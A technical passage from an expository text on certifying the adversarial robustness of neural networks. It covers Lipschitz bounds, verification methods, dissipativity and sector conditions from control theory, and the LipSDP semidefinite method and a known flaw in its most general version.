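One remedy is to compute L exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. On each piece, every ReLU either passes its input on, with slope 1, or outputs zero, with slope 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the slopes of the scores on a piece are the entries of W₂DW₁, where D is the diagonal matrix of the ReLUs' slopes. L is the largest spectral norm of W₂DW₁ over all the patterns of ones and zeros that some input produces. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

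Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. A program that did so could also maximise any convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended this result to all ℓp norms. With two hidden layers, even approximating L to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

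Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly can take too long even when the network has few inputs. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and a program can check them one by one. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons and ten inputs, this bound is already 10²⁰. Froese and colleagues showed that such enumeration is essentially the best possible method, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under the same assumption, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant even to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of inputs.

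These theorems concern the worst network of a given size, so the bound for a particular network can still be tight. For example, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used matrix inequalities to compute bounds close to the true Lipschitz constant for networks trained on handwritten digits.

### A small constant and a large margin

Even an exact value of L would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius, because no valid certificate can exceed the true distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin was 10.2 at the photograph itself and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network whose L was at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, so by the formula its margin was 0.24 · √2, or about 0.34. The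 standard network's margin was thirty times as large, but a much smaller change to the image could change its answer.

As with the linear classifier, scaling up the scores raises the margin without making the network more robust. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles both M and L, so the radius M / (√2 · L) stays the same. Ordinary training still encourages this scaling because a larger margin lowers the loss. With two classes, raising the margin from 1.2 to 2.4 lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.26 to 0.09. A small L doesn't help either if the margin shrinks with it. Dividing the scores of the ten-layer example by 59,049 lowers the bound on L to 1, but it also lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.00002.

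Training therefore has to increase the margin relative to L. One way is to use layers with a fixed Lipschitz bound, so that training cannot simply scale up the scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead changed the loss and left the layers unconstrained. At each training step they computed an upper bound on L and used it to add √2 · L · c to the score of every class except the correct one, where c is the radius they wanted. The correct class then had to outscore the others by enough to be certified at c, and scaling up the scores increased the added term in proportion.

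On handwritten digits this increased the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than 0.97, the median distance at which the attack had fooled the ordinary network. The bound on L tightened from 40 times the estimated constant to 1.42 times. Results were weaker for a 16-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. Half the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, and accuracy without an attack was 96.4 per cent, against 98.3 per cent with conventional training. A modified version raised the median radius above 0.08, but its accuracy dropped to 86 per cent.

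### Exact verification, convex relaxation and randomised smoothing

Exact verification settles whether any change of size up to ε alters the answer at one given input. Once a solver has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear and the solver can search for a counterexample with a linear program. Each ReLU it fixes splits the problem in two, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes, so n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ linear programs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided many of the splits by postponing them. They proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, including that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also claimed to prove that the verification problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability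 in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in that proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

Convex relaxation and bound propagation give up completeness for speed. Again for one input at a time, they prove a lower bound on the correct class's lead that holds for every change up to ε. The crudest form passes intervals through the network. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and x lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2, although it never exceeds 1. A convex relaxation also tracks how each ReLU depends on x. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. In deeper networks, the bounds usually remain somewhat loose, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Convex relaxation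 takes far less computation than exact verification, but Brau and colleagues judge it still too slow for systems that must respond in real time.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under the noise, the new classifier's label is constant within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula places no conditions on the original network, but sampling can only estimate the probabilities, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Certifying a large radius also takes many noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, then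 at 99.9 per cent confidence p_A is at least 0.993 and the radius, with σ still 0.5, is about 1.23. A radius of 1.91 requires 100,000 copies that all receive the same label.

### One bound for every input

Exact verifiers and convex relaxations repeat their computation for each new input, and randomised smoothing draws new samples. A global bound on L moves most of the work to a single computation after training. Certifying an input then takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division, whereas the CIFAR-10 verification runs of Ladner and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. The inequality that defines L holds for every pair of inputs, so the same proof covers images created after the bound was computed. A camera system could report a certified radius with each answer.

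The Lipschitz and convex-relaxation certificates were each much stronger in the norm they were designed for. The margin-trained digit network of Tsuzuku and colleagues had a median certified radius of 1.02 in the ℓ2 norm, which allows a change of only 0.036 per pixel if the attacker changes all 784 pixels equally. Kolter and Wong, using convex relaxation on the same architecture, had certified more than 94 per cent of images against ℓ∞ changes of 0.1. But their guarantee covers all ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.1, about a tenth of the Lipschitz certificate's median radius.

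A global bound also has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs that resemble no real image, whereas a local bound covers only the neighbourhood of x. In the ordinary digit network, the difference was small. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the global constant was only 1.13 times the typical local one, while computing the global constant layer by layer had inflated it fortyfold. For that network, at least, a better way of combining the layers would have improved the certificates far more than analysing each input separately.

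## Dissipativity, sector bounds and incremental stability

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a network's output can move for a given change in input, but it ignores direction. ReLU and the function −x both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, although only −x decreases as its input increases. Control theorists use a wider family of inequalities that can constrain the direction of a change as well as its size. They developed these inequalities for circuits and machines, whose internal state changes over time, so the original definitions involve that state.

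### Supply and storage

In control notation, u is a system's input, y its output and x its state, so an image given to a classifier is now u. The state changes at the rate ẋ = g(x, u), and the output is y = h(x, u).

Jan Willems introduced the theory of dissipative systems in 1972. In his later tutorial, Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, builds the definition from two functions. The supply rate s(u, y) is the rate at which some quantity, such as energy, flows into the system. The storage V(x) is the amount the system holds in state x. A system is dissipative with respect to s if some storage V, never negative, satisfies

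V(x(t₂)) − V(x(t₁)) ≤ ∫ s(u(t), y(t)) dt, integrated from t₁ to t₂,

for every trajectory and every pair of times t₁ < t₂. The stored amount can never rise by more than the supply has delivered, and the system loses the difference.

A simple example is a capacitor and a resistor in parallel, each of size one. Let u be the current fed in and x the voltage across them, which is also the output y. The voltage obeys ẋ = −x + u, the stored energy is V = ½x², and the power delivered is uy. The stored energy changes at the rate xẋ = uy − y², where y² is the rate at which the resistor gives off heat. If the capacitor starts empty, two seconds of unit current deliver 1.135 units of energy, of which 0.374 are stored in the capacitor and 0.761 become heat.

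The storage V has to be non-negative to limit how much energy can be extracted. Between times t₁ and t₂, the net energy extracted is at most V(x(t₁)) − V(x(t₂)), which cannot exceed V(x(t₁)). If V had no lower bound, the system might deliver unlimited energy. Willems uses "cyclo-dissipative" for the weaker property of satisfying the inequality with a storage of any sign.

If nothing flows in or out, the supply rate is zero and V cannot increase. V is then a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving a system stable without solving its equations. Willems presents dissipativity as the natural extension of Lyapunov's idea to systems with inputs.

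Someone still has to find a storage. For linear systems with a quadratic supply rate, it is enough to look among quadratic functions of the state. In the circuit, trying V = qx² with supply uy turns the dissipation inequality into

2qx² + (1 − 2q)ux ≥ 0 for all u and x.

This holds exactly when the matrix with rows (2q, ½ − q) and (½ − q, 0) is positive semidefinite, and the only solution is q = ½. A condition like this, on a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns, is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Willems notes that the search for storages brought LMIs to prominence in control theory.

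### Gain, cones and passivity

Other conditions use only a system's inputs and outputs. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) trace this approach back to H. S. Black's 1927 feedback amplifier. In a feedback loop of two components, each component's output becomes part of the other's input, so a disturbance can circulate and grow. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for rough features of the components that would prevent this growth, and proved three theorems.

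The first uses gain, the smallest γ for which ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ for every input u and its output y. If the product of the gains around the loop is less than one, the signals in the loop stay bounded. For example, if the two components have gains of 0.5 and 1.5, each trip round the loop leaves at most 0.75 of a disturbance, and the total over all trips is at most 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times the original.

The second uses cones. A component lies in the cone with centre c and radius r if its output never strays far from a fixed multiple of its input:

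‖y − cu‖ ≤ r‖u‖.

If the cones of the two components have suitable proportions, the loop again stays bounded. A gain bound is the special case c = 0.

The third uses positivity, which control theorists now usually call passivity. For a component without memory, passivity means that the input u and output y satisfy u·y ≥ 0, so the output never points against the input. Zames required both components to be positive and one of them to be strongly positive with finite gain.

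Neither small gain nor passivity implies the other. The function y = −0.5u has a gain of 0.5, but it is not passive, because u·y = −0.5u² is negative for every non-zero input. The function y = 100u is passive but has a gain of 100. An engineer can safely connect a passive amplifier in the right kind of loop, however large its gain. But passivity alone gives no guarantee for a classifier under attack, because it allows any amount of amplification.

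### One quadratic form

All these conditions are cases of a single supply rate with three matrices,

s(u, y) = yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu.

*Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity* (Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for neural networks, and *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2023) lists the choices of Q, S and R that produce each property. For a component without memory, the condition s(u, y) ≥ 0 gives the following.

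| Property | Q | S | R | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at most γ | −I | 0 | γ²I | ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ |
| Passivity | 0 | ½I | 0 | u·y ≥ 0 |
| Passivity with indices δ, ν | −δI | ½I | −νI | u·y ≥ δ‖y‖² + ν‖u‖² |
| Cone with centre c, radius r | −I | cI | (r² − c²)I | ‖y − cu‖ ≤ r‖u‖ |
| Sector with slopes a and b | −I | ½(a + b)I | −abI | (y − au)·(bu − y) ≥ 0 |

Two of these entries differ from Xu and Sivaranjani's list. For the sector, they give S = (a + b)I, which is twice the correct value under their definition. With a = 0 and b = 1, their matrices would admit every slope from 0 to 2. For gain, they give Q = −½I and R = γI, which limit the gain to √(2γ), not γ.

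Conventions also vary between papers. *Convex equilibrium-free stability and performance analysis of discrete-time nonlinear systems* (Koelewijn, Weiland and Tóth, 2024) attaches Q to the input and R to the output, so its gain condition is (γ²I, 0, −I). Copying a triple of matrices from one paper into a formula from another can therefore give the wrong inequality.

For a single input and output, the sector condition confines the graph of y against u to the region between two lines through the origin, with slopes a and b. With several inputs and the same number of outputs, it confines y to a ball whose diameter runs from au to bu. The ball has centre ½(a + b)u and radius ½(b − a)‖u‖, so sectors and cones are the same sets written with different parameters.

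### Why the inequality has to apply to differences

Robustness concerns how much the output changes when an image is altered. The ordinary gain condition compares every input with zero, which for an image means entirely black, so it provides little information about how much the outputs for two similar photographs can differ.

A bound on a function's gain does not limit its slope. For example, the function f(x) = x·sin(100x) of a single number x has a gain of at most 1, because a sine never exceeds 1 in size and so |f(x)| ≤ |x|. But its slope is sin(100x) + 100x·cos(100x), which is about 86 at x = 1. Suppose a classifier takes its label from the sign of f. At x = 1 the value of f is about −0.506, and a change of 0.0054 in x flips the label. If 1 were also a Lipschitz constant for f, no change smaller than 0.506 could do so.

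The incremental version of a property replaces u and y with the differences Δu = u₂ − u₁ and Δy = y₂ − y₁, and requires the inequality to hold for every pair of inputs. An incremental gain bound on a memoryless function is exactly a Lipschitz bound. The function x·sin(100x) has no finite incremental gain, because its steepest slopes grow without bound as x increases.

A property can also hold incrementally but fail in its ordinary form. The constant function y = 5 has an incremental gain of zero, but no γ satisfies ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ at u = 0. Neural networks often give a non-zero output for a zero input because their layers add biases, and taking differences cancels the biases. Because of this, Xu and Sivaranjani can adjust a trained network's weights until an incremental condition holds, then retrain the biases to recover accuracy without breaking the condition.

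For linear systems, the ordinary and incremental versions coincide. Piengeon and Guiver (2024), in *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability*, attribute this to superposition, meaning that the difference between two responses of a linear system is itself a response. The distinction matters only for nonlinear systems, which include every network with ReLUs. Zames had already dealt with both versions in 1966. For each of his theorems on boundedness, he proved a counterpart on continuity, which concerns how the signals respond to small changes.

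### From two passivity indices to a gain bound

The passivity indices δ and ν measure how far a system exceeds passivity, or falls short of it, at its output and its input respectively. (Here δ is a number, and Δu is the attacker's change.) In incremental form the condition is

Δu·Δy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0.

If δ is positive, this inequality limits the gain. Dividing by δ and rearranging gives

‖Δy‖² − (1/δ)Δu·Δy ≤ −(ν/δ)‖Δu‖².

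Adding ‖Δu‖²/(4δ²) to both sides makes the left side a perfect square:

‖Δy − Δu/(2δ)‖² ≤ ((1 − 4δν)/(4δ²)) ‖Δu‖².

The output change therefore lies in a ball around Δu/(2δ) with radius √(1 − 4δν)/(2δ) times ‖Δu‖. No point of the ball is farther from the origin than the centre's distance plus the radius, so

‖Δy‖ ≤ ((1 + √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ)) ‖Δu‖.

The sector's two slopes are (1 − √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ) and (1 + √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ). The bound cannot be improved because a linear function with the upper slope satisfies the original condition and reaches the bound.

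A sector with slopes a and b whose sum is positive has indices δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b). The slopes of a ReLU lie between 0 and 1, so its indices are δ = 1 and ν = 0. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero, has δ ≈ 0.91 and ν ≈ 0.09.

The product δν can be at most ¼, because otherwise the right side of the squared inequality would be negative for every non-zero Δu. At exactly ¼ the radius is zero, and the only functions that satisfy the inequality are y = u/(2δ) plus a constant. If δ is zero, the inequality limits Δy in one direction only and allows any gain. If δ is negative, Δy must lie outside a ball, which also allows any gain.

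The bound depends on both indices. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) states that every system with δ > 0 has a gain of 1/δ. This is correct if ν is zero or positive, because the square root is then at most 1, but it fails for negative ν. For example, the function y = 2u satisfies the condition with δ = 1 and ν = −3, since 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, but its gain is 2, not 1. The full formula gives a bound of 2.30 for these indices.

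A Lipschitz bound fits the general quadratic form, with Q = −I, S = 0 and R = γ²I. Aquino and colleagues describe it as a special case of their framework, but their results for whole networks fix S at ½I, and no choice of the passivity indices δ and ν then gives a Lipschitz bound exactly. A Lipschitz bound is a sector with slopes −γ and γ, so it is centred on zero. The sector given by the passivity indices is centred on 1/(2δ), which can approach zero but never equal it. For instance, slopes of −1 and 1.01 correspond to δ = 100 and ν = −101.

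Control engineers use the indices to offset a shortage in one component with a surplus in another. Cyrus and Lessard (2021), in *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems*, restate a theorem of Vidyasagar's about loops in which the second component's output is subtracted from the first one's input. The loop is stable if δ₁ + ν₂ and δ₂ + ν₁ are both positive. The function y = −0.5u has indices δ₁ = 0 and ν₁ = −0.5. If the second component is y = u, it satisfies the inequality with δ₂ = 0.6 and ν₂ = 0.4. The two sums are then 0.4 and 0.1, so the loop is stable. If the second component is y = 2u, no choice of indices meets the conditions. Every signal in that loop returns at full strength and with the same sign, so the loop does not damp disturbances.

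### Incremental stability, input differences and contraction

Several further notions apply to systems with a state, and they are easy to confuse. Each compares two copies of the same system.

Incremental stability concerns copies of a system that receive the same input but start in different states. Koelewijn and colleagues call a system incrementally stable if, for any tolerance, there is a starting distance such that copies that start within that distance of each other always stay within the tolerance. The distance may depend on the tolerance, but not on where the copies start. If the gap between the copies also shrinks to zero over time, the system is incrementally asymptotically stable.

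Incremental stability is a stronger requirement than ordinary stability, which compares a trajectory with a resting point. Consider a system with the update rule x_(t+1) = 0.5·x_t·sin(100x_t). The state at least halves in size at every step, so it goes to zero from any start. But near x = 1,000, two copies that are 0.01 apart can be about 420 apart one step later, and the gap can be larger still if they start farther from zero. No single starting distance keeps the copies close wherever they start, so the system is not incrementally stable. Koelewijn and colleagues note that incremental stability does imply stability around every equilibrium, meaning every state in which the system can rest under a constant input.

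Incremental input-to-state stability lets the inputs differ too. It requires a bound of the form

‖Δx(t)‖ ≤ β(‖Δx(0)‖, t) + ρ(largest ‖Δu‖ up to time t).

The term β decays to zero over time, and ρ goes to zero as the difference between the inputs does. When the inputs are equal, ρ is zero, leaving incremental asymptotic stability.

Contraction returns to equal inputs but fixes the speed. The gap has to shrink exponentially, so that for some constants C ≥ 1 and λ > 0

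‖Δx(t)‖ ≤ C·e^(−λt)·‖Δx(0)‖.

Contraction implies incremental asymptotic stability. Piengeon and Guiver remark that contraction analysis and the study of incremental stability have essentially the same aims, but the two properties are not equivalent.

Contraction does not by itself imply incremental input-to-state stability. In the system ẋ = −x + u², two copies with the same input approach each other at the rate e^(−t), so the system is contracting. With constant inputs of 0 and 0.1, the states settle 0.01 apart, but with inputs of 100 and 100.1 they settle about 20 apart. The gap grows without limit as the inputs grow, even when they differ by only 0.1, so no function ρ of the input difference alone can bound it.

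An extra condition links the two notions. Suppose that changing the input by Δu at a fixed state changes ẋ by at most K‖Δu‖, and that the system contracts at rate λ with C = 1. In the long run, the distance between two states is then at most K/λ times the largest difference between their inputs. If the inputs in the example are restricted to between −10 and 10, K is 20 and λ is 1, so an input difference of 0.1 leaves the states at most 2 apart in the long run.

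The converse implication also fails. The system ẋ = −x³ + u is incrementally input-to-state stable: the long-run gap between two trajectories is at most (4d)^(1/3), where d is the largest difference between their inputs. But the system is not contracting, because contraction requires the gap to shrink exponentially, and trajectories near zero converge more slowly than that. With zero input, a trajectory that starts at 1 is still 0.07 from the one at rest at zero after 100 seconds, and 0.007 from it after 10,000 seconds. Any decaying exponential would eventually fall below this gap.

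Incremental dissipativity connects these notions to supply rates. Koelewijn and colleagues define it with a storage function V(x₁, x₂) of both copies' states and a supply rate that depends on both pairs of inputs and outputs. If the supply rate is γ²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖² and both copies receive the same input, the supply rate is zero or negative, so V cannot rise. If V is also zero when the two states coincide and positive otherwise, and some technical conditions hold, then V is a Lyapunov function for the gap between the states and the system is incrementally stable. For asymptotic stability, V must strictly decrease whenever the states differ.

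### What remains for a network without a state

A trained feed-forward classifier computes its scores from the current image alone. It has no state for a storage to depend on, so V is a constant and the left side of the dissipation inequality is zero. The accumulated supply must then be non-negative for every sequence of inputs. A sequence may consist of a single input, so the supply must be non-negative for each input separately. In the incremental version, the whole theory reduces to

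ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔyᵀSΔu + ΔuᵀRΔu ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs.

Aquino and colleagues use a pointwise inequality of this kind as their definition. This loses nothing for a classifier, but it is stricter than Willems's definition for a system with memory. For example, if the capacitor in the circuit is charged to x = 1 and the current is u = −1, then uy = −1. The circuit is passive and is returning energy it stored earlier, but the pointwise inequality would wrongly rule it out. Xu and Sivaranjani nevertheless define dissipativity pointwise for systems that change over time.

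Cyrus and Lessard derive the small-gain, passivity and conic results from one statement about inner products that needs no notion of time, so the algebra still holds when time is dropped. Those results concern feedback loops, which a feed-forward classifier does not have. The inequalities can still be applied to such a classifier, along with methods for combining them from layer to layer.

Incremental stability and contraction hold trivially for a classifier, because two copies that receive the same image give the same scores, however fragile the classifier is. The only remaining question is how much the scores change when the inputs differ, and the Lipschitz constant is the relevant measure of this for robustness.

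Rahnama and colleagues treat the network's weights and biases as the state and the training steps as time. This state stops changing once training ends, and their robustness analysis uses only the map from input to output. They describe their incremental gain condition as more general than Lipschitz continuity, partly because it need hold only for inputs in a local set. But requiring the condition for all pairs of inputs in that set is the definition of Lipschitz continuity on the set.

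Passivity is harder to transfer than gain. The product Δu·Δy is defined only if the input and output have the same number of entries, but a digit classifier takes in 784 pixels and outputs ten scores. Padding the shorter vector with zeros makes the product computable, and Xu and Sivaranjani padded the input in their numerical example. But the result depends on which score is paired with which pixel.

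Whether a layer is passive depends on the order of its outputs, even when it has as many outputs as inputs. The identity map, which sends (u₁, u₂) to itself, is passive. Swapping its outputs gives (u₂, u₁), which turns a change of (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so Δu·Δy is −2 and the swapped map is not passive. Yet both maps have a gain of 1, and a later layer could undo the swap. Activation functions such as ReLU don't have this problem, because each output has its own input.

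A sector with a finite upper slope provides a certificate, since its gain bound can serve as L in the margin formula. But the lower slope adds nothing at that last step if the centre c is zero or positive. The attacker can choose the direction of Δu that shrinks the lead fastest, so the best radius provable from the sector alone is M/(√2·(c + r)), where M is the margin and c + r is the upper slope. A network in the sector from 0 to 2 therefore gets the same radius as one in the sector from −2 to 2.

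Knowing the lower limit on a function's slope can tighten the bound while it is being computed. Consider y = u − ReLU(u), which keeps negative inputs and sets positive ones to zero. If we know only that ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its slope could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the best bound on the gain of y is 1 + 1 = 2. If we also know that ReLU's slope is never below 0, the slope of y must lie between 0 and 1, and the bound drops to 1. For ten such functions in a row, the bound is 1,024 without the lower limit and 1 with it.

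## Certifying a trained network with matrix inequalities

A trained network has hundreds or thousands of activation functions joined by weight matrices, too many for anyone to combine their slope limits by hand. A convex solver can combine them if each neuron's limits are written as a quadratic inequality.

### One inequality for each neuron

Feed two inputs to the same network and write Δ for the difference between the two runs. For neuron i, Δv_i is the difference in the number that enters the activation function, and Δz_i is the difference in the number that leaves it. Suppose a straight line between any two points on the activation's graph has a slope between α and β. Then Δz_i lies between αΔv_i and βΔv_i, and so

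(Δz_i − αΔv_i)(βΔv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

This is the incremental sector bound of the previous section for a single neuron. The slopes of ReLU and of the S-shaped function tanh lie between 0 and 1, and those of the sigmoid between 0 and ¼. With α = 0 and β = 1, the inequality becomes

Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

For example, if a ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2, and the left side is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.

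The inequality uses only the activation's slope limits, so any bound derived from it also holds for every network with the same weights and activations within those limits, including one whose neurons output their inputs unchanged. This simplification makes the mathematics manageable, but the bound may exceed the network's own Lipschitz constant.

### Adding the inequalities up

To prove that L is a Lipschitz bound, we need L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 0, where Δx is the change in the input and Δy the change in the scores. This has to hold whenever all the neuron inequalities hold. The S-procedure, a standard tool in control theory, replaces this conditional statement with an unconditional one. It looks for multipliers λ_i ≥ 0, one per neuron, such that

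L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − Σ 2λ_i Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and of the Δz_i, including combinations that the network can never produce. (The factor 2 only keeps fractions out of the matrix.) If such multipliers exist, the proof takes one line. For any two real inputs, the sum is non-negative because every λ_i is non-negative and every neuron inequality holds, so L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² is at least as large as the sum and cannot be negative.

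Finding the multipliers is a convex problem. The biases cancel in the differences, so Δv_i and Δy depend linearly on Δx and the Δz_i. The left side is therefore a quadratic form in those variables, and it is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on L² and the λ_i, so the condition is an LMI. Minimising L² subject to this LMI is a semidefinite program (SDP), and standard solvers find its global minimum.

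If no multipliers can be found for some L, the network may still satisfy the bound L, because the S-procedure gives only a sufficient condition.

### The absolute value as a two-neuron network

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a network with one input and two hidden neurons. Its first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, and its second is a row with entries 1 and 1. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product of norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, which is twice the true constant of 1.

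The neurons' inputs change by Δx and −Δx, and the output changes by Δz₁ + Δz₂. If both multipliers equal t, the quadratic form has this matrix.

| | Δx | Δz₁ | Δz₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | L² | −t | t |
| **Δz₁** | −t | 2t − 1 | −1 |
| **Δz₂** | t | −1 | 2t − 1 |

With t = 1 and L = 1, the matrix has rows (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Its quadratic form is (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never negative, so the LMI holds and proves the bound L = 1. This bound is half the product of norms and equals the true constant.

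For example, if x goes from −1 to 2, then Δx = 3, Δz₁ = 2 and Δz₂ = −1, and |x| rises by 1. The expression in each neuron's inequality equals 2, so the weighted sum is 2 × (2 + 2) = 8. This equals L²Δx² − Δy² = 9 − 1. The square is zero, as it is for every pair of inputs to this network.

The product of norms is too high because the two layers' worst cases cannot occur together. The first layer stretches most when the two neurons move in opposite directions, and the second when they move in the same direction. The neuron inequalities rule out movement in the same direction, since Δz₁ can only have the sign of Δx and Δz₂ only the opposite sign.

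If the multiplier t is below 1, setting Δx = 0 and Δz₁ = Δz₂ = 1 makes the form negative, so no L satisfies the LMI. If t is 1 or more, the smallest provable L is √t. Choosing t = 4 therefore gives L = 2, which is no better than the product. A solver searches over t and L together and finds t = 1, which gives L = 1.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues applied this construction to networks of any depth in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* and called the method LipSDP. They write the matrix with the opposite signs and require it to be negative semidefinite, which is the same condition. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. Each neuron's inequality involves only its own layer and the one before, so all the non-zero entries lie in blocks on or next to the diagonal.

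The method has three versions. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which is enough for |x|. It is faster than LipSDP-Neuron but usually gives a higher bound. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons.

On networks with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant than the two rival methods that Fazlyab and colleagues tested. Its bounds were also close to ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖, the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. LipSDP cannot return a value below this norm, because its neuron inequalities allow every slope to be 1 at once. The true constant can be smaller, although the paper treats the norm as a lower bound on it. For example, the network ReLU(−ReLU(x)) outputs zero for every x, so its constant is 0, but its weights multiply to −1, so the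 norm is 1. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP's bounds were nearly as low as the method allows, but not that they were close to the true constant.

The same experiments offer some support for adversarial training. Networks trained against PGD had lower LipSDP bounds than conventionally trained networks, so a method that runs no attacks detected at least part of their added robustness.

### A flaw in the most general version

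LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most accurate version. Its extra multipliers rest on the fact that all the neurons use the same activation function. For a single input, the points (v_i, z_i) and (v_j, z_j) of two ReLU neurons lie on the same curve, so the line between them has a slope between 0 and 1, and

(z_i − z_j)((v_i − v_j) − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

This is true, and *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) reviews the multipliers in this one-input form. But a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, and LipSDP-Network replaced every v and z in the inequality with the differences Δv and Δz. That version involves four points on the curve, two for each neuron, and the slope limit does not relate the change in one neuron to the change in another.

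Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at zero. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The first neuron's input has risen by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output has risen by 1 less. The left side is therefore −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, or −3 with the factor 2 that LipSDP includes. (The paper prints −2, apparently an arithmetic slip, but the sign is all that the argument needs.)

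They also showed what the false inequality does to a certificate. Their example is a network with one input and two tanh neurons,

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount and Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. The supposed inequality then reads −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the two outputs to change equally. Since f depends only on the difference between them, it would have to be constant. The LMI is accordingly feasible for every positive L, however small, and LipSDP-Network would "prove" that f barely changes. In fact f falls by 0.56 between x = 0 and x = 1.

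A classifier with such a bound would receive very large certified radii, and nothing in the solver's output would look wrong, because the matrix does have the required sign. The error is in the lemma that connects the matrix to the network.

Experiments had not revealed the flaw either. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost coincided with ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖ and took this as evidence that the bounds were accurate. But a method that is sometimes unsound can also return low numbers that look like tight bounds, so good results on examples do not prove that a verifier is sound, any more than they prove that a defence is robust.

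Dropping the pairwise multipliers corrects the error and leaves the proofs for LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer intact, but other work had already adopted the flawed class. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) split LipSDP's large constraint into smaller ones and offered an adjustable parameter for tighter bounds. According to a later paper by Xu and Sivaranjani, the bounds are valid only when that parameter is zero. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) both mention the error and use multipliers that avoid it. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents LipSDP with the original class and cites the false lemma for it. Anyone who implements the method from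 a textbook-style account should check that the multiplier matrix is diagonal.

### The cost of one large matrix

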